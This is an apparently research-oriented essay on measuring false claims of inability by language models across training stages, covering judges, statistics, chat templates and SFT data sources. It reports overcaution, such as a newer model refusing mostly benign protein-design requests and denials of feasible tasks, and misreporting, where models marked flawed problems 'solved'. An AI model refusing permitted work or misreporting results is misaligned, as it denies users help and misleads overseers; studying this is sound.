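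Giving the model a set of answers to choose from creates a similar difficulty. In their study of paired solvable and impossible problems, Yang and Wang first had each reply end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". When they retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for an explanation of the defect, three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the solvable ones. An option labelled "cannot" could invite denials that the model wouldn't otherwise make, so a test of false denials should let the model answer freely.

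The tester also has to decide how many answers to collect per prompt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and took one answer. The biology RefusalBench used a temperature of 0.7 and took five. One answer at zero takes little compute and is nearly repeatable, but it can't show whether a model denies a task almost always or only slightly more often than not. Five answers can, but they are still evidence about only one task.

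### Labelling the answers

Five labels cover most of what comes back:

- **Denial**: the model says that it can't or may not do the task, and doesn't do it.
- **Attempt**: it tries to do the whole task, well or badly.
- **Partial**: it does some of the task and leaves out a substantial part.
- **Deflection**: it changes the subject, answers an easier question, or declines without claiming an inability or a ban.
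- **Unreadable**: the answer is blank, cut off or incoherent, as many base-model answers may be.

Deflections need their own label because models differ in how they avoid a task. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b deflected none. If training turned explicit denials into vague, unhelpful answers, a yes-or-no count of denials would show an improvement that users wouldn't notice.

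A model may also deny that it can do a task and then do it, as in "I can't read files, but here is a summary of your text". The engineering study found the reverse. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total, and in 11 of those replies the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". For both kinds of answer, a tester can record what the model claimed separately from what it did. A false denial followed by a good summary is still false, but it belongs in a separate count from denials that leave the task undone.

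The stated reason should also be recorded separately. The biology RefusalBench labels each answer with one of five compliance levels and, separately, one of 16 reasons. The reason closest to a false denial is "capability_hedge", which covers claims of inability, and a test on feasible items could use it almost unchanged. A bare "I can't help with that" is still ambiguous, so the denial rate is worth reporting both with and without such answers.

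Evaluators have to settle all these rules before anyone sees results. RefusalBench defines its main refusal measure in two ways. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while its results section counts direct and indirect refusals. The choice hardly matters there, since the totals are 30.4% and 30.2%, but it would matter a lot in a comparison with a base model that produced many unreadable answers.

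### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Thousands of answers are too many to label by hand, so most studies use a judge, either a list of phrases or another language model. The two make different mistakes. When RefusalBench compared a phrase list with three model judges on 150 answers, they agreed on whether the answer was a refusal in 97.3% of cases. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list had missed. When FitzGerald and colleagues used a model judge alone, it marked many complete answers as refusals or deflections. The military content typically triggered the judge's own safety training, and it then misinterpreted the task. They switched to searching for phrases such as "i can't" first and sending only the matches to the judge. This removes many false alarms but misses denials in unusual words.

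Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they may make the same mistakes. FitzGerald and colleagues found that three judge models agreed on 98.6% to 99.4% of answers, but they had not yet compared the judges with human labels. Human labels have limits too, since von Recum and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about the reasons for refusals. In RefusalBench, nearly all the answers flagged for serious disagreement were ones where the judges disputed the type of refusal, not whether there was one. A count of false denials depends on the type, so a judge that is reliable on ordinary refusals may be less reliable here.

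The tester therefore needs a hand-labelled sample from which to estimate two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real denials that the judge labels as denials. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true denial rate, the rate the judge reports is

observed = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the real denials it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

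*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 reports a denial rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or 2.3%. In 1,000 feasible items, there would be about 23 real denials. The judge would flag 21 of them, along with about 29 of the other 977 answers. More than half of the answers it flags would therefore not be denials, even though it classifies about 97% of all answers correctly.

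When denials are rare, the corrected denial rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which takes a lot of hand-labelling to estimate precisely. Suppose the estimate of 0.97 came from 200 answers that weren't denials, six of which the judge flagged. A 95% interval for the specificity then runs from about 0.94 to 0.99, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 4%. Reading every flagged answer by hand is often a better use of time, since at these rates there are only about 50 per 1,000 items. Estimating how many denials the judge missed still requires reading a random sample of the unflagged answers.

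If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake at both checkpoints, its false alarms largely cancel when the tester subtracts one denial rate from the other. But its mistakes may differ, because each training stage changes how the model writes. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 on the SFT model's answers and 0.99 on the DPO model's would show a two-point fall in denials even if neither model had made any. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include answers from every checkpoint, and the labellers shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer.

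### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

Every checkpoint answers the same tasks, so we can compare any two checkpoints task by task. Which checkpoint denies more depends only on the tasks that one denies and the other does not.

Suppose the SFT and DPO models from one pipeline share 400 feasible items. Both deny 15 of them, only the SFT model denies another 22, and only the DPO model denies another 9. The rates are 37/400 and 24/400, or 9.25% and 6%, so the stage difference is a fall of 3.25 points. If DPO had no overall effect, the 31 items that changed should have split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With the usual correction for small counts, the statistic is

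(|22 − 9| − 1)² / (22 + 9) = 144 / 31 = 4.65

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03. That is the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. A test that ignored the pairing and simply compared 37 with 24 would give about 0.08. The pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between items. Even so, a 95% interval for the fall runs from about half a point to 6 points, so the data fit both a trivial effect and a large one.

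The biology RefusalBench used this design on three successive versions of Claude Opus, giving each the same 141 prompts five times. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, only three responses switched to a refusal and three switched away from one. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 responses became refusals and only one went the other way. Repeated responses to one prompt aren't independent, so it is safer to rely on the majority response to each prompt. By that measure, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, with no changes in the other direction.

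The prompts came in matched groups, which served the same purpose as infeasible twins. Each group contained a benign request, a borderline one and one with potential for misuse, all for the same kind of protein-design task. Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were of benign requests. Opus 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest requests, so any new refusals had to be of less risky ones, and the gap between its refusal rates for the riskiest and the benign requests fell from 67 percentage points to 23. This is a precedent for the method, but it doesn't measure false denials, because nearly all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy, and some or all may have come from filters outside the model.

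In the Opus comparison, Weidener and colleagues also adjusted for having three pairs of versions to compare. They required a *p*-value below 0.0167, a third of the usual 0.05, to limit the risk that one pair would appear to differ by luck. Tülu 3 8B also has three steps to compare, and by the same standard the invented fall of 3.25 points would not count as significant if the tester had examined all three. More items would make a fall of that size easier to detect, but they would not account for variation between training runs, because the test treats both sets of weights as fixed.

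## Base models and chat templates as sources of false differences

Comparing denials task by task works well when both checkpoints answer the request, but a base model often doesn't. After "Summarise the text below", it may write a summary, repeat the instruction or drift on to another subject. The step from the base model to the SFT model is therefore the hardest to measure, and it also matters most for tracing a denial back to pretraining.

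Chat templates can also create false differences. Developers usually add a chat template at SFT and sometimes change the system prompt for later models, so a tester who runs each checkpoint in its default format may mistake the effect of a different prompt for a change in the model.

### Unreadable answers

Suppose a tester gives a base model 1,000 feasible tasks and gets 40 denials, 560 attempts and 400 unreadable answers. The tester could report the result in three ways:

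- The model denied 4% of the tasks, because 40 of the 1,000 answers were denials.
- It denied 6.7% of the tasks that it answered readably, which is 40 out of 600.
- It would have denied between 4% and 44% of the tasks if it had answered them all readably, because nobody knows what the other 400 answers would have been.

With *n* tasks, *D* denials and *U* unreadable answers, the range runs from *D*/*n* to (*D* + *U*)/*n*. Its width is the share of unreadable answers.

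The 6.7% figure is right only if the model would have denied the 400 missing tasks as often as the others, and there is little reason to expect that. Denials may be over-represented among the readable answers, because a denial can be one stock sentence, which is easier to finish readably than a long summary. They could also be under-represented, if the model rambles most on unusual tasks and those are the ones it would otherwise deny.

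Now suppose the SFT model gives 100 denials and 10 unreadable answers on the same tasks, for a range of 10% to 11%. A tester who drops the unreadable answers will report a rise from 6.7% to 10.1%. Based on the full ranges, the true change could be anything from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 7. The tester could be sure that denials had risen only if fewer than 6% of the base model's answers were unreadable, which would keep its upper limit below the SFT model's lower limit of 10%.

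The 4% figure still accurately describes what the base model wrote. But to judge whether pretraining taught the model to say it can't do tasks, readers need the range, or at least the share of unreadable answers printed next to the rate.

An unreadable answer is also weak evidence about a model's ability. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that the base models they tested rarely gave valid responses to instructions. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B, the base of Tülu 3 8B. Yet it averaged 59.9 on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.2 for a version they had fine-tuned on Alpaca in the usual way. On the school maths test GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 55.7 and the fine-tuned version 51.0. The base model was at least as capable overall as the fine-tuned one,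 but it hadn't been trained to reply to instructions.

### Refusals before any assistant training

When a base model answers readably, it may refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* compared three base models with chat models trained from them: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

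The 48% are safety refusals, not false denials. The 3% is more relevant, but it includes every kind of refusal, and some of the harmless requests may have been beyond the models' abilities. The equal rates also don't show that chat training left false denials unchanged, because the phrase count treats a base model's rambling answer the same as a chat model's helpful one when neither opens with a refusal.

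The researchers warned against relying on the exact rates for base models, because small edits to the prompt can change the output a lot. They had needed such edits to get answers at all. The Qwen base model worked with Qwen's chat template, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with Gemma's, so they added colons and changed the label for the answering side from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant to avoid giving the base model too many hints.

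In a follow-up check in the discussion under the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when Vicuna's description came first, even though the description mentioned no rules about refusing. That 87-point difference is about twice the average gap between the base and chat models in the main experiment. Denials of harmless tasks may not change as much, but the result is a strong reason not to trust a base-model rate from a single prompt.

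In some of its refusals, Pythia claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. The researchers had already seen this in LLaMA 1 and called it "incompetent refusal". It is the nearest thing to a false denial that anyone has described in a base model. Many of the LLaMA 1 examples came from trials in which the researchers deliberately pushed the model towards refusing harmless requests, so we can't use them to estimate how often it would refuse without that push. Some of the claims may also have been true, because LLaMA 1 was weak by later standards and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

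People disagree about where base models learned to refuse. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include copied ChatGPT answers. Some commenters thought the developers' choices mattered more. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which could leave few examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. The Qwen 2 report mentions instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar material.

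LLaMA 1 is evidence against the ChatGPT explanation because it refused about half of the harmful requests, even though Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. One commenter who had blamed filtering withdrew the comment because of LLaMA 1, but still thought filtering might help explain why newer base models refuse more fluently. One of the post's authors offered the simpler guess that "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is extremely common on the internet.

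Pretraining could cause false denials even if the training data contains none. Someone who writes on a forum that they don't know how to fix a boiler is probably telling the truth, but if a base model produces a similar sentence when asked to summarise a paragraph it can summarise well, the denial is false. Researchers could use Olmo 3's open data to check whether statements of inability come mostly from people or from copied assistant conversations. However, the Olmo 3 base model isn't a clean test of web text alone, because Ai2 included assistant conversations in its midtraining.

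### Getting a base model to answer

The simplest way to reduce unreadable answers is to write the request as a plain-text conversation, with "User" before the request and "Assistant" where the reply should go. Web text contains many dialogues in this form, so the model has a fair chance of continuing with an answer. It may then write the user's next message as well, so the tester should cut the output off there.

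These labels also influence the answer. One commenter on the refusal post observed that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The word "assistant" may also prompt claims of inability if the model was trained on many assistant transcripts that contain them. A plain layout that suits the base model may suit the later checkpoints less well, because SFT trained them in a different format. With Olmo 3, the tester should also try separating messages with blank lines instead of labels, which is how Ai2 formatted the conversations in midtraining.

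Worked examples give the model more help by showing what an answer looks like and where it should end. URIAL, a prompting method for base models, places a fixed preamble and three example exchanges before the user's request. An and colleagues found that example answers can work even without their matching requests, which suggests that base models mostly need examples of the kind of text to produce.

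The drawback is that the examples also show how willing the assistant is. If all of them are full, confident answers, the base model will probably deny fewer tasks. If one explains a limit, the model may deny more. To check, the tester can prepare two sets of examples that differ only in whether one example truthfully states a limit, and run both sets at every checkpoint. If the base model's denial rate goes from 2% with one set to 15% with the other, neither number describes what the model learned in pretraining, because both depend heavily on the examples.

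Another option is to train the base model a little on answers alone, without the requests they respond to. An and colleagues call this response tuning. Each training example is a marker for the assistant's turn followed by an answer. At test time, the model receives a request as usual. They tried this on four base models, using the answers from three public datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 52,000 examples.

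Human raters accepted 90% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma 2 9B and 84% from the 2B version, averaged over the three datasets. Since training never paired a request with an answer, the models must have learned to interpret requests during pretraining. But they followed instructions less precisely. On a test that breaks instructions down into separate requirements, the response-tuned Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them, compared with 77% for a version trained on requests paired with answers.

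An and colleagues then added refusals to the training answers, again without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. In several safety tests, the models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on full request-answer pairs. This probably matters for false denials too. If a model can learn which requests to refuse without seeing them paired with refusals, it might learn when to say "I can't open links" in the same way, and it might well say it in response to some of the wrong requests.

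Response tuning changes the base model, though, so the tester is no longer measuring the original. The tuned model would learn how often to deny from the answers it was tuned on, and would learn to attempt everything if they contained no denials. The tuning can also reduce ability. The response-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.6 on GSM8K, down from 55.7, so some items the base model could do would no longer be feasible. Response tuning is useful evidence about which requests a base model understands, but a denial rate from it shouldn't appear in the base model's row of a results table.

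### Comparing the probability of two fixed replies

A tester can avoid unreadable answers altogether by not letting the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with the weights can calculate how likely it is to give a particular reply. The tester writes one denial and one opening of an attempt for each task, for instance "I can't summarise text" and "Here is a summary". For checkpoint *k* and prompt *x*, the score is

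*s*(*k*, *x*) = log *P*(denial | *k*, *x*) − log *P*(attempt | *k*, *x*)

where the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply in place. A score above zero means that the denial is the more likely of the two. Here is an invented example, using natural logarithms:

| Checkpoint | Probability of the denial | Probability of the attempt | Score |
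|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0002 | 0.002 | −2.3 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.3 | −3.4 |

Between the base and the SFT model, the denial and the attempt both become 150 times more likely, so the score stays the same. In this example, SFT has taught the model to reply like an assistant without making the denial more likely relative to the attempt. DPO then makes the denial less likely without changing the probability of the attempt.

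The method produces a score for every task at every checkpoint without a judge, but the score depends on the exact wording of the replies. If SFT taught the model to say "I'm unable to" instead of "I can't", the score would fall even if the model denied as many tasks as before. The tester can reduce this risk by writing perhaps ten denials and ten attempts per task and adding the probabilities within each group before taking logarithms. No reply in a group should be the beginning of another, or some of the probability would be counted twice.

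Long replies are usually less likely than short ones because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Using the same replies at every checkpoint partly corrects for this, but a model that has become more fluent in one style may still give replies in that style a higher probability. The score also ignores everything after the fixed words, so it won't show when a model opens with "I can't" and then does the task. Olmo 3's Think models need particular care because they normally write out their reasoning first, and placing a reply directly after the request would put them in a situation that was rare in their training.

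A score also isn't a rate. Before relying on it for the base model, the tester should check it on the SFT and DPO models, which give readable answers. If the tasks with the highest scores are also the ones those models say they can't do in free answers, the score is probably measuring the right thing. Otherwise, there's no reason to trust it on the base model.

None of these methods gives a base model's true denial rate, and a single true rate probably doesn't exist. A base-to-SFT difference is more convincing if it has the same sign with plain labels, with both sets of worked examples, and in the probability scores.

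### Why the template changes along with the weights

Chat templates usually contain special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for jobs such as marking the start of a user's message. The model learns a list of numbers for each entry from text that contains it. If a special token never appeared in pretraining, the base model has had no chance to learn what it means. Testing such a model with the full chat template partly measures how it responds to unfamiliar symbols.

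SFT teaches the model these tokens and changes its other behaviour at the same time. Suppose the tester gives the base model plain labels and the SFT model its chat template. Writing *d*(model, format) for the denial rate, the difference splits into two parts:

*d*(SFT, chat) − *d*(base, plain) = [*d*(SFT, chat) − *d*(SFT, plain)] + [*d*(SFT, plain) − *d*(base, plain)]

The first bracketed term compares two formats on the same weights, and the second compares two sets of weights in the same format. Separating them requires also running the SFT model with plain labels.

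The split can depend on which change the tester makes first. If the tester instead ran the base model in the chat template and then changed the weights, the sizes of the two parts might be quite different. This would happen if SFT had trained the model to deny being able to do tasks mainly when the prompt uses the template. The weights and the template would then produce the denials jointly, so the points couldn't be meaningfully divided between them.

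### How much a template can change a result

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of interaction in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with each of five prompt templates, then tested each model with all five. The table below shows the percentage of maths problems solved for four of the templates. The fine-tuned rows are averages over three training runs.

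| Template used in fine-tuning | Tested in plain text | Tested in Alpaca format | Tested with chat markers | Tested with chat markers and Meta's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| Plain text | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Alpaca format | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 24.0 |
| Chat markers | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| Chat markers and Meta's system prompt | 20.9 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

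The original model's score ranged from 6.5% to 20.3% even though its weights never changed. Adding Meta's recommended system prompt, which asks for helpful and safe answers, cut the score by about two thirds. The figures count only correct answers, so the drop could come from more mistakes or more refusals.

The Alpaca row is more worrying for anyone comparing training stages. Fine-tuning raised the score by 25 points when the test used the Alpaca format, but lowered it by 9 points when the test used plain text. A tester who had used only one of these formats would have confidently concluded either that training raised the score or that it lowered it, depending on the format.

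Lyu and colleagues didn't count false denials, but they found that a model's ability varies with the template. The tester should therefore decide which tasks are feasible before comparing templates and use the same list throughout. Otherwise, a bad template would remove tasks from the denominator as well as change the answers. Each fine-tuned model also scored best with the template used in its training, which suggests that a habit of denial learned in SFT could be strongest in the SFT format and weaker elsewhere. Running every checkpoint only in plain text might hide that habit.

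Their safety results fit that suspicion. The model fine-tuned with plain chat markers gave fully harmful answers to 11% of a set of direct harmful requests in the same format, but to only about 1% when Lyu and colleagues added Meta's system prompt at test time. They therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and then including one when people use the model.

System prompts also affect refusals, as in the biology RefusalBench. In XSTest, Llama 2 refused many more of the safe prompts with Meta's default system prompt than without it. This result concerns over-refusal, not false denials, but it makes a comparison hard to defend if the system prompt changes between checkpoints.

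### Olmo 3's templates

With Olmo 3, such a change can happen without the tester noticing. Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, a record of the templates used in training and release, lists several mismatches:

- **7B Instruct:** the SFT, DPO and final models share one template.
- **32B Instruct:** the SFT and DPO models share that template too, but the final model has a different system prompt, which tells it that it is Olmo. Ai2 wanted it to match the public demo, where edits to the system prompt had made the model more reliable.
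- **7B Think:** the SFT data had Olmo's identity written into the prompt, but after what Ai2 calls "a minor miscommunication", the DPO and final models have a slightly different template.
- **32B Think:** the training template left out the identity statement, and the released version adds a marker that starts the model's reasoning.

If denials changed between the 32B Instruct DPO model and the final one, a tester using the default templates couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning or the new system prompt caused the change. The 7B Instruct models are better for this purpose, at least for comparing SFT with the final model.

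The default system prompt in their shared template calls the model a "function-calling AI assistant" and continues, "You do not currently have access to any functions," according to a copy of Ai2's model card that armandosds posted as *Olmo 3 7B Instruct*. Functions here are tools, such as a web search or a clock. The template code that Alelcv27 published in *Olmo3-7B-Code / chat_template.jinja*, for a model derived from Olmo 3, inserts this sentence whenever the user supplies neither a system prompt nor a list of tools. So a tester who types only "Summarise the text below" may also be sending the model a statement that it has no access to functions.

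The statement is true if there are no tools, and a summary doesn't need any. But a model could easily go from "no access to any functions" to "I don't have access to your text", particularly if its training data contained many sentences like the second. However, Ai2 prepared the training data with this template, and roughly 1.9 million of the Instruct SFT examples had nothing to do with tools. If most of them had no system prompt of their own, the model was repeatedly trained to give ordinary, helpful answers after the statement and may have learned to ignore it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the statement's effect on denials.

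A tester could measure the effect of the default system prompt's last sentence by running the same tasks with and without it, changing nothing else. If false denials dropped when the sentence was removed, that would show that it contributes to them. However, removing it would also make the prompt less like the training data, so if denials rose, unfamiliarity could be the reason.

Whether a custom system prompt avoids the "no functions" sentence depends on the version of the template. In the copy that yujiepan uploaded as *olmo-3 / chat_template.jinja*, the default prompt just describes a helpful AI assistant, but the code adds the sentence to any custom system prompt that comes without tools. A tester who wrote a neutral system prompt to keep conditions equal would therefore introduce the sentence. Outside users uploaded these copies and may have altered them, so the only way to confirm what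 a given checkpoint receives is to check the text that the official release produces.

The program that runs the model can also affect which instructions the model receives. *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, a version converted for the program llama.cpp, includes a small fix to the template. The original code checks whether the list of tools is "none", but llama.cpp leaves the list undefined, which doesn't count as "none". In code like Alelcv27's, an undefined list would trigger the branch for users who have tools, and the model could receive instructions for calling functions that nobody has supplied.

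If the tester describes a clock tool in the user's message but doesn't register it through the chat template, the system prompt may still state that no functions are available. A model that then says it can't tell the time is following one of two contradictory statements. The tester shouldn't count that answer as a false denial, because the fault is in the test item.

The sample code on the model cards could also mislead a tester. The 7B card's code applies the chat template to a user's question. The code in Ai2's *olmo 3.1 32b instruct*, the card for the final 32B model, prompts the model with "Language modeling is" and no template, as does the code in the card for the 32B SFT model. Someone who adapted each card's example would test the 7B model as an assistant and the 32B model as a text-completer, and might attribute the difference in results to model size.

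### Running every checkpoint under every template

The safest design is to test every checkpoint on every task under every template. The grid below is an invented example for a pipeline with the same mismatch as 32B Instruct, where the SFT and DPO models come with a "no functions" prompt and the final model comes with an identity prompt. Each cell shows the false denial rate, plus the share of unreadable answers where that share is large.

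| | Plain labels | Chat template, "no functions" prompt | Chat template, identity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4% (10% unreadable) | 3% (70% unreadable) | 3% (70% unreadable) |
| SFT | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| DPO | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Final | 6% | 11% | 7% |

With the default templates, the false-denial rates for the last three models are 15%, 11% and 7%. The four-point drop at the final training stage comes entirely from the system prompt, because the DPO and final models have identical rates in every format.

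The step from SFT to DPO looks different because the rate falls in all three columns, by one, four and two points, so the prompt can't be the only cause. But the size of the fall depends on the format, so publishing only the four-point figure would be misleading.

The comparison with the base model is still the least reliable. The rate of false "I can't do that" answers rises 11 points, from 4% for the base model with plain labels to 15% for the SFT model with the "no functions" prompt. Eight of those points are the difference between the two formats on the same SFT weights, and the other three are the difference between the base and SFT weights with plain labels. Even the three-point rise is uncertain, because 10% of the base model's plain-label answers were unreadable, so its rate could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The base model's results in the chat template are almost useless, because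 70% of the answers were unreadable and the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 73%.

Testing four checkpoints with three templates on 400 tasks, with five answers per task, produces 24,000 answers. A tester could reduce this by trying a small sample first and dropping any template that makes no difference. The tester should also choose in advance which template's results to treat as the main ones. The format the models were trained in is the natural choice for the steps after SFT, and plain labels are probably the best available for the step from the base model to SFT.

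For each cell, the tester should save the complete text that reached the model, including special tokens, and publish it with the rates. Template settings alone aren't enough. Ai2 notes that a release can contain two copies of its template in different files, and that the Transformers library gives priority to one of them. If the copies differ, a tester who reads the wrong file will describe a prompt the model never received.

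## How supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to say it cannot

If a model denies more tasks after SFT than before it, and the prompt format is the same, the first place to look is the example answers. SFT adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it minimises

loss = −[log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)]

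which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The prompt's own tokens normally stay out of the sum. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, left them out when they fine-tuned models on a filtered part of the Tülu 3 data.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true.

Most of the loss on a stock denial comes from its first token. For example, if "I'm sorry, but I can't" is six tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 5% and each of the others 90%, the first token adds 3.00 to the loss (using natural logarithms) and the other five add 0.53 in total. Training on this answer therefore mainly makes the model more likely to begin with "I'm", since it already tends to complete the phrase from there.

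The opening can spread to prompts that only resemble the training ones. Suppose the data contains 100 requests for pictures. Ninety ask for photographs and get a denial, and ten ask for keyboard art and get a drawing. If the model hasn't learned to tell the two kinds apart, it has to give the denial the same probability *p* every time, and its average loss on the choice is

−[0.9 log *p* + 0.1 log(1 − *p*)]

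This is lowest when *p* = 0.9. The model would then deny about 90% of requests for keyboard art, even though every denial in its training data was correct. At a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely token, it would deny all of them.

How much a short denial influences training also depends on how the training program combines the losses from different examples. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library could weight every example equally instead of every token, so each token of a 15-token denial would count 40 times as much as each token of a 600-token answer. They switched to summing the loss over all tokens, which generally gave better scores on their early data mixes. The switch should also have reduced the influence of short denials, though nobody appears to have measured this.

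### Likely sources in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 data

The same few datasets are the likeliest sources of denials in both projects' SFT data.

| Source | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,227 | 10,957 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 41,100 | 49,965 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 38,315 | 49,373 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 83,054 | 302,406 |
| Hard-coded or identity examples | 240 | 290 | 69 |
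| Tool-use conversations | none | none | 227,579 |
| Whole mix | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix make up about 12% of the Tülu 3 mix. The share of refusals must be lower, because some of the safety prompts are harmless. Most refusals are probably proper safety refusals, but any that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" still train the model to use that opening.

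CoCoNot is only 1.2% of the mix, but it teaches statements of inability directly. Its prompts fall into five groups: unsafe, incomplete, indeterminate, humanising and unsupported requests. In an unsupported request, the user asks for something the model cannot produce, such as a photograph from a text-only model, and the right answer is to say so. Because the dataset is public, anyone can count the unsupported requests and read the answers.

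WildChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and Tülu 3 uses some that GPT-4 answered. People ask chatbots for links, pictures and today's news, so GPT-4's answers probably include many statements about its limits that no dataset designer planned. Ai2 removed answers with information about models or their developers. This filter would catch "As a model made by OpenAI, I can't browse the internet", but would probably miss "I can't browse the internet".

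The hard-coded examples are 24 prompts, each repeated ten times, with answers that Ai2's staff wrote by hand. A researcher could read them all in a few minutes.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 reused most of the safety prompts in a mix more than twice as large as the earlier one, so the three safety and noncompliance sets fell to about 4% of the Think data and 5% of the Instruct data. Ettinger and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 write new answers to the chat and safety prompts for the Think models, and they replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with GPT-4.1's for the Instruct models. Researchers can compare different models' answers to the same prompt to help determine whether a denial depends on the request or on the model that answered it.

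They also filtered out answers that mentioned other developers or a model's knowledge cutoff date, and removed or thinned out WildChat requests for images. In informal tests, filtering by topic improved the model's behaviour. The extra filtering for the 32B Think model removed another 678 CoCoNot examples (about 7%) and 6,845 WildChat examples (about 8%), but left the largest maths set unchanged.

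The tool-use conversations are another direct source. Language models wrote about 200,000 of them in full, including the user's messages and the results from imaginary tools. Ettinger and colleagues designed the prompts for these conversations to include "refusals due to inadequate information or tools".

### How a true denial becomes false

A model that writes training answers is often called a teacher, and the model that learns from them is called a student. A teacher may correctly write that it can't do something, but the same statement can be false when the student repeats it.

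| Denial in the teacher's answer | Why it could be true of the teacher | Why it could be false of the student |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't search the web" | It had no search tool | The user has connected one |
| "I know nothing after 2021" | Its training text ended that year | The student's training text is newer |
| "That document is too long for me" | It could take in only a few thousand tokens | Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 |

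Removing mentions of cutoff dates works fairly well, because the old date does not apply to a student model trained on newer text. Statements like "I can't search the web" are harder to filter, because they are still correct whenever the student has no search tool.

The student can learn when to use such a denial only if the training text shows the reason for it. In Olmo 3's tool-use data, the system prompt lists the available tools, so the model can learn to say it cannot do a task when the necessary tool is missing and to attempt the task when the tool is there. An ordinary chat log may not mention that the teacher had no browser, so the student's training text contains only a request followed by a denial.

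The tool lists also make errors easier to find, because a researcher can check any claim that no suitable tool exists against the list. Any wrong claims would be false denials in the training data. A denial may also have been false for the teacher model, as with GPT-4o's claim that a list of a thousand numbers was too long, in which case the student copies the mistake.

### Refusals in other public datasets

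von Recum and colleagues, whose division of refusals into "cannot" and "should not" came up earlier, built their collection by searching public training datasets. They started with known refusals, used a numerical measure of similarity to find more like them, and had a language model check the candidates. GPT-4o then suggested categories for each refusal, and one of eight human annotators corrected them.

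The result was 8,650 labelled refusals. More than half, 4,894, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of conversations between real users and various models. OpenOrca supplied 1,315, Natural Instructions 1,182 and ShareGPT 884, with a few more from Alpaca and Dolly. None of these datasets appears under its own name in the Tülu 3 mix, and Ai2 left out ShareGPT because the users who shared those conversations had not agreed to their use in training. WildChat is the closest match to LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a search of WildChat might turn up similar refusals.

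The refusals covered both branches of the classification. About 72% had one label and 26% had two, but the labels may make the data look tidier than it is, because GPT-4o proposed one category for each refusal before a person saw it.

In the four-annotator sample described earlier, at least three annotators chose the same category in more than 70% of cases, but 10.2% of the refusals received four or more different categories. Krippendorff's alpha between each annotator and the majority ranged from 0.497 to 0.608, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

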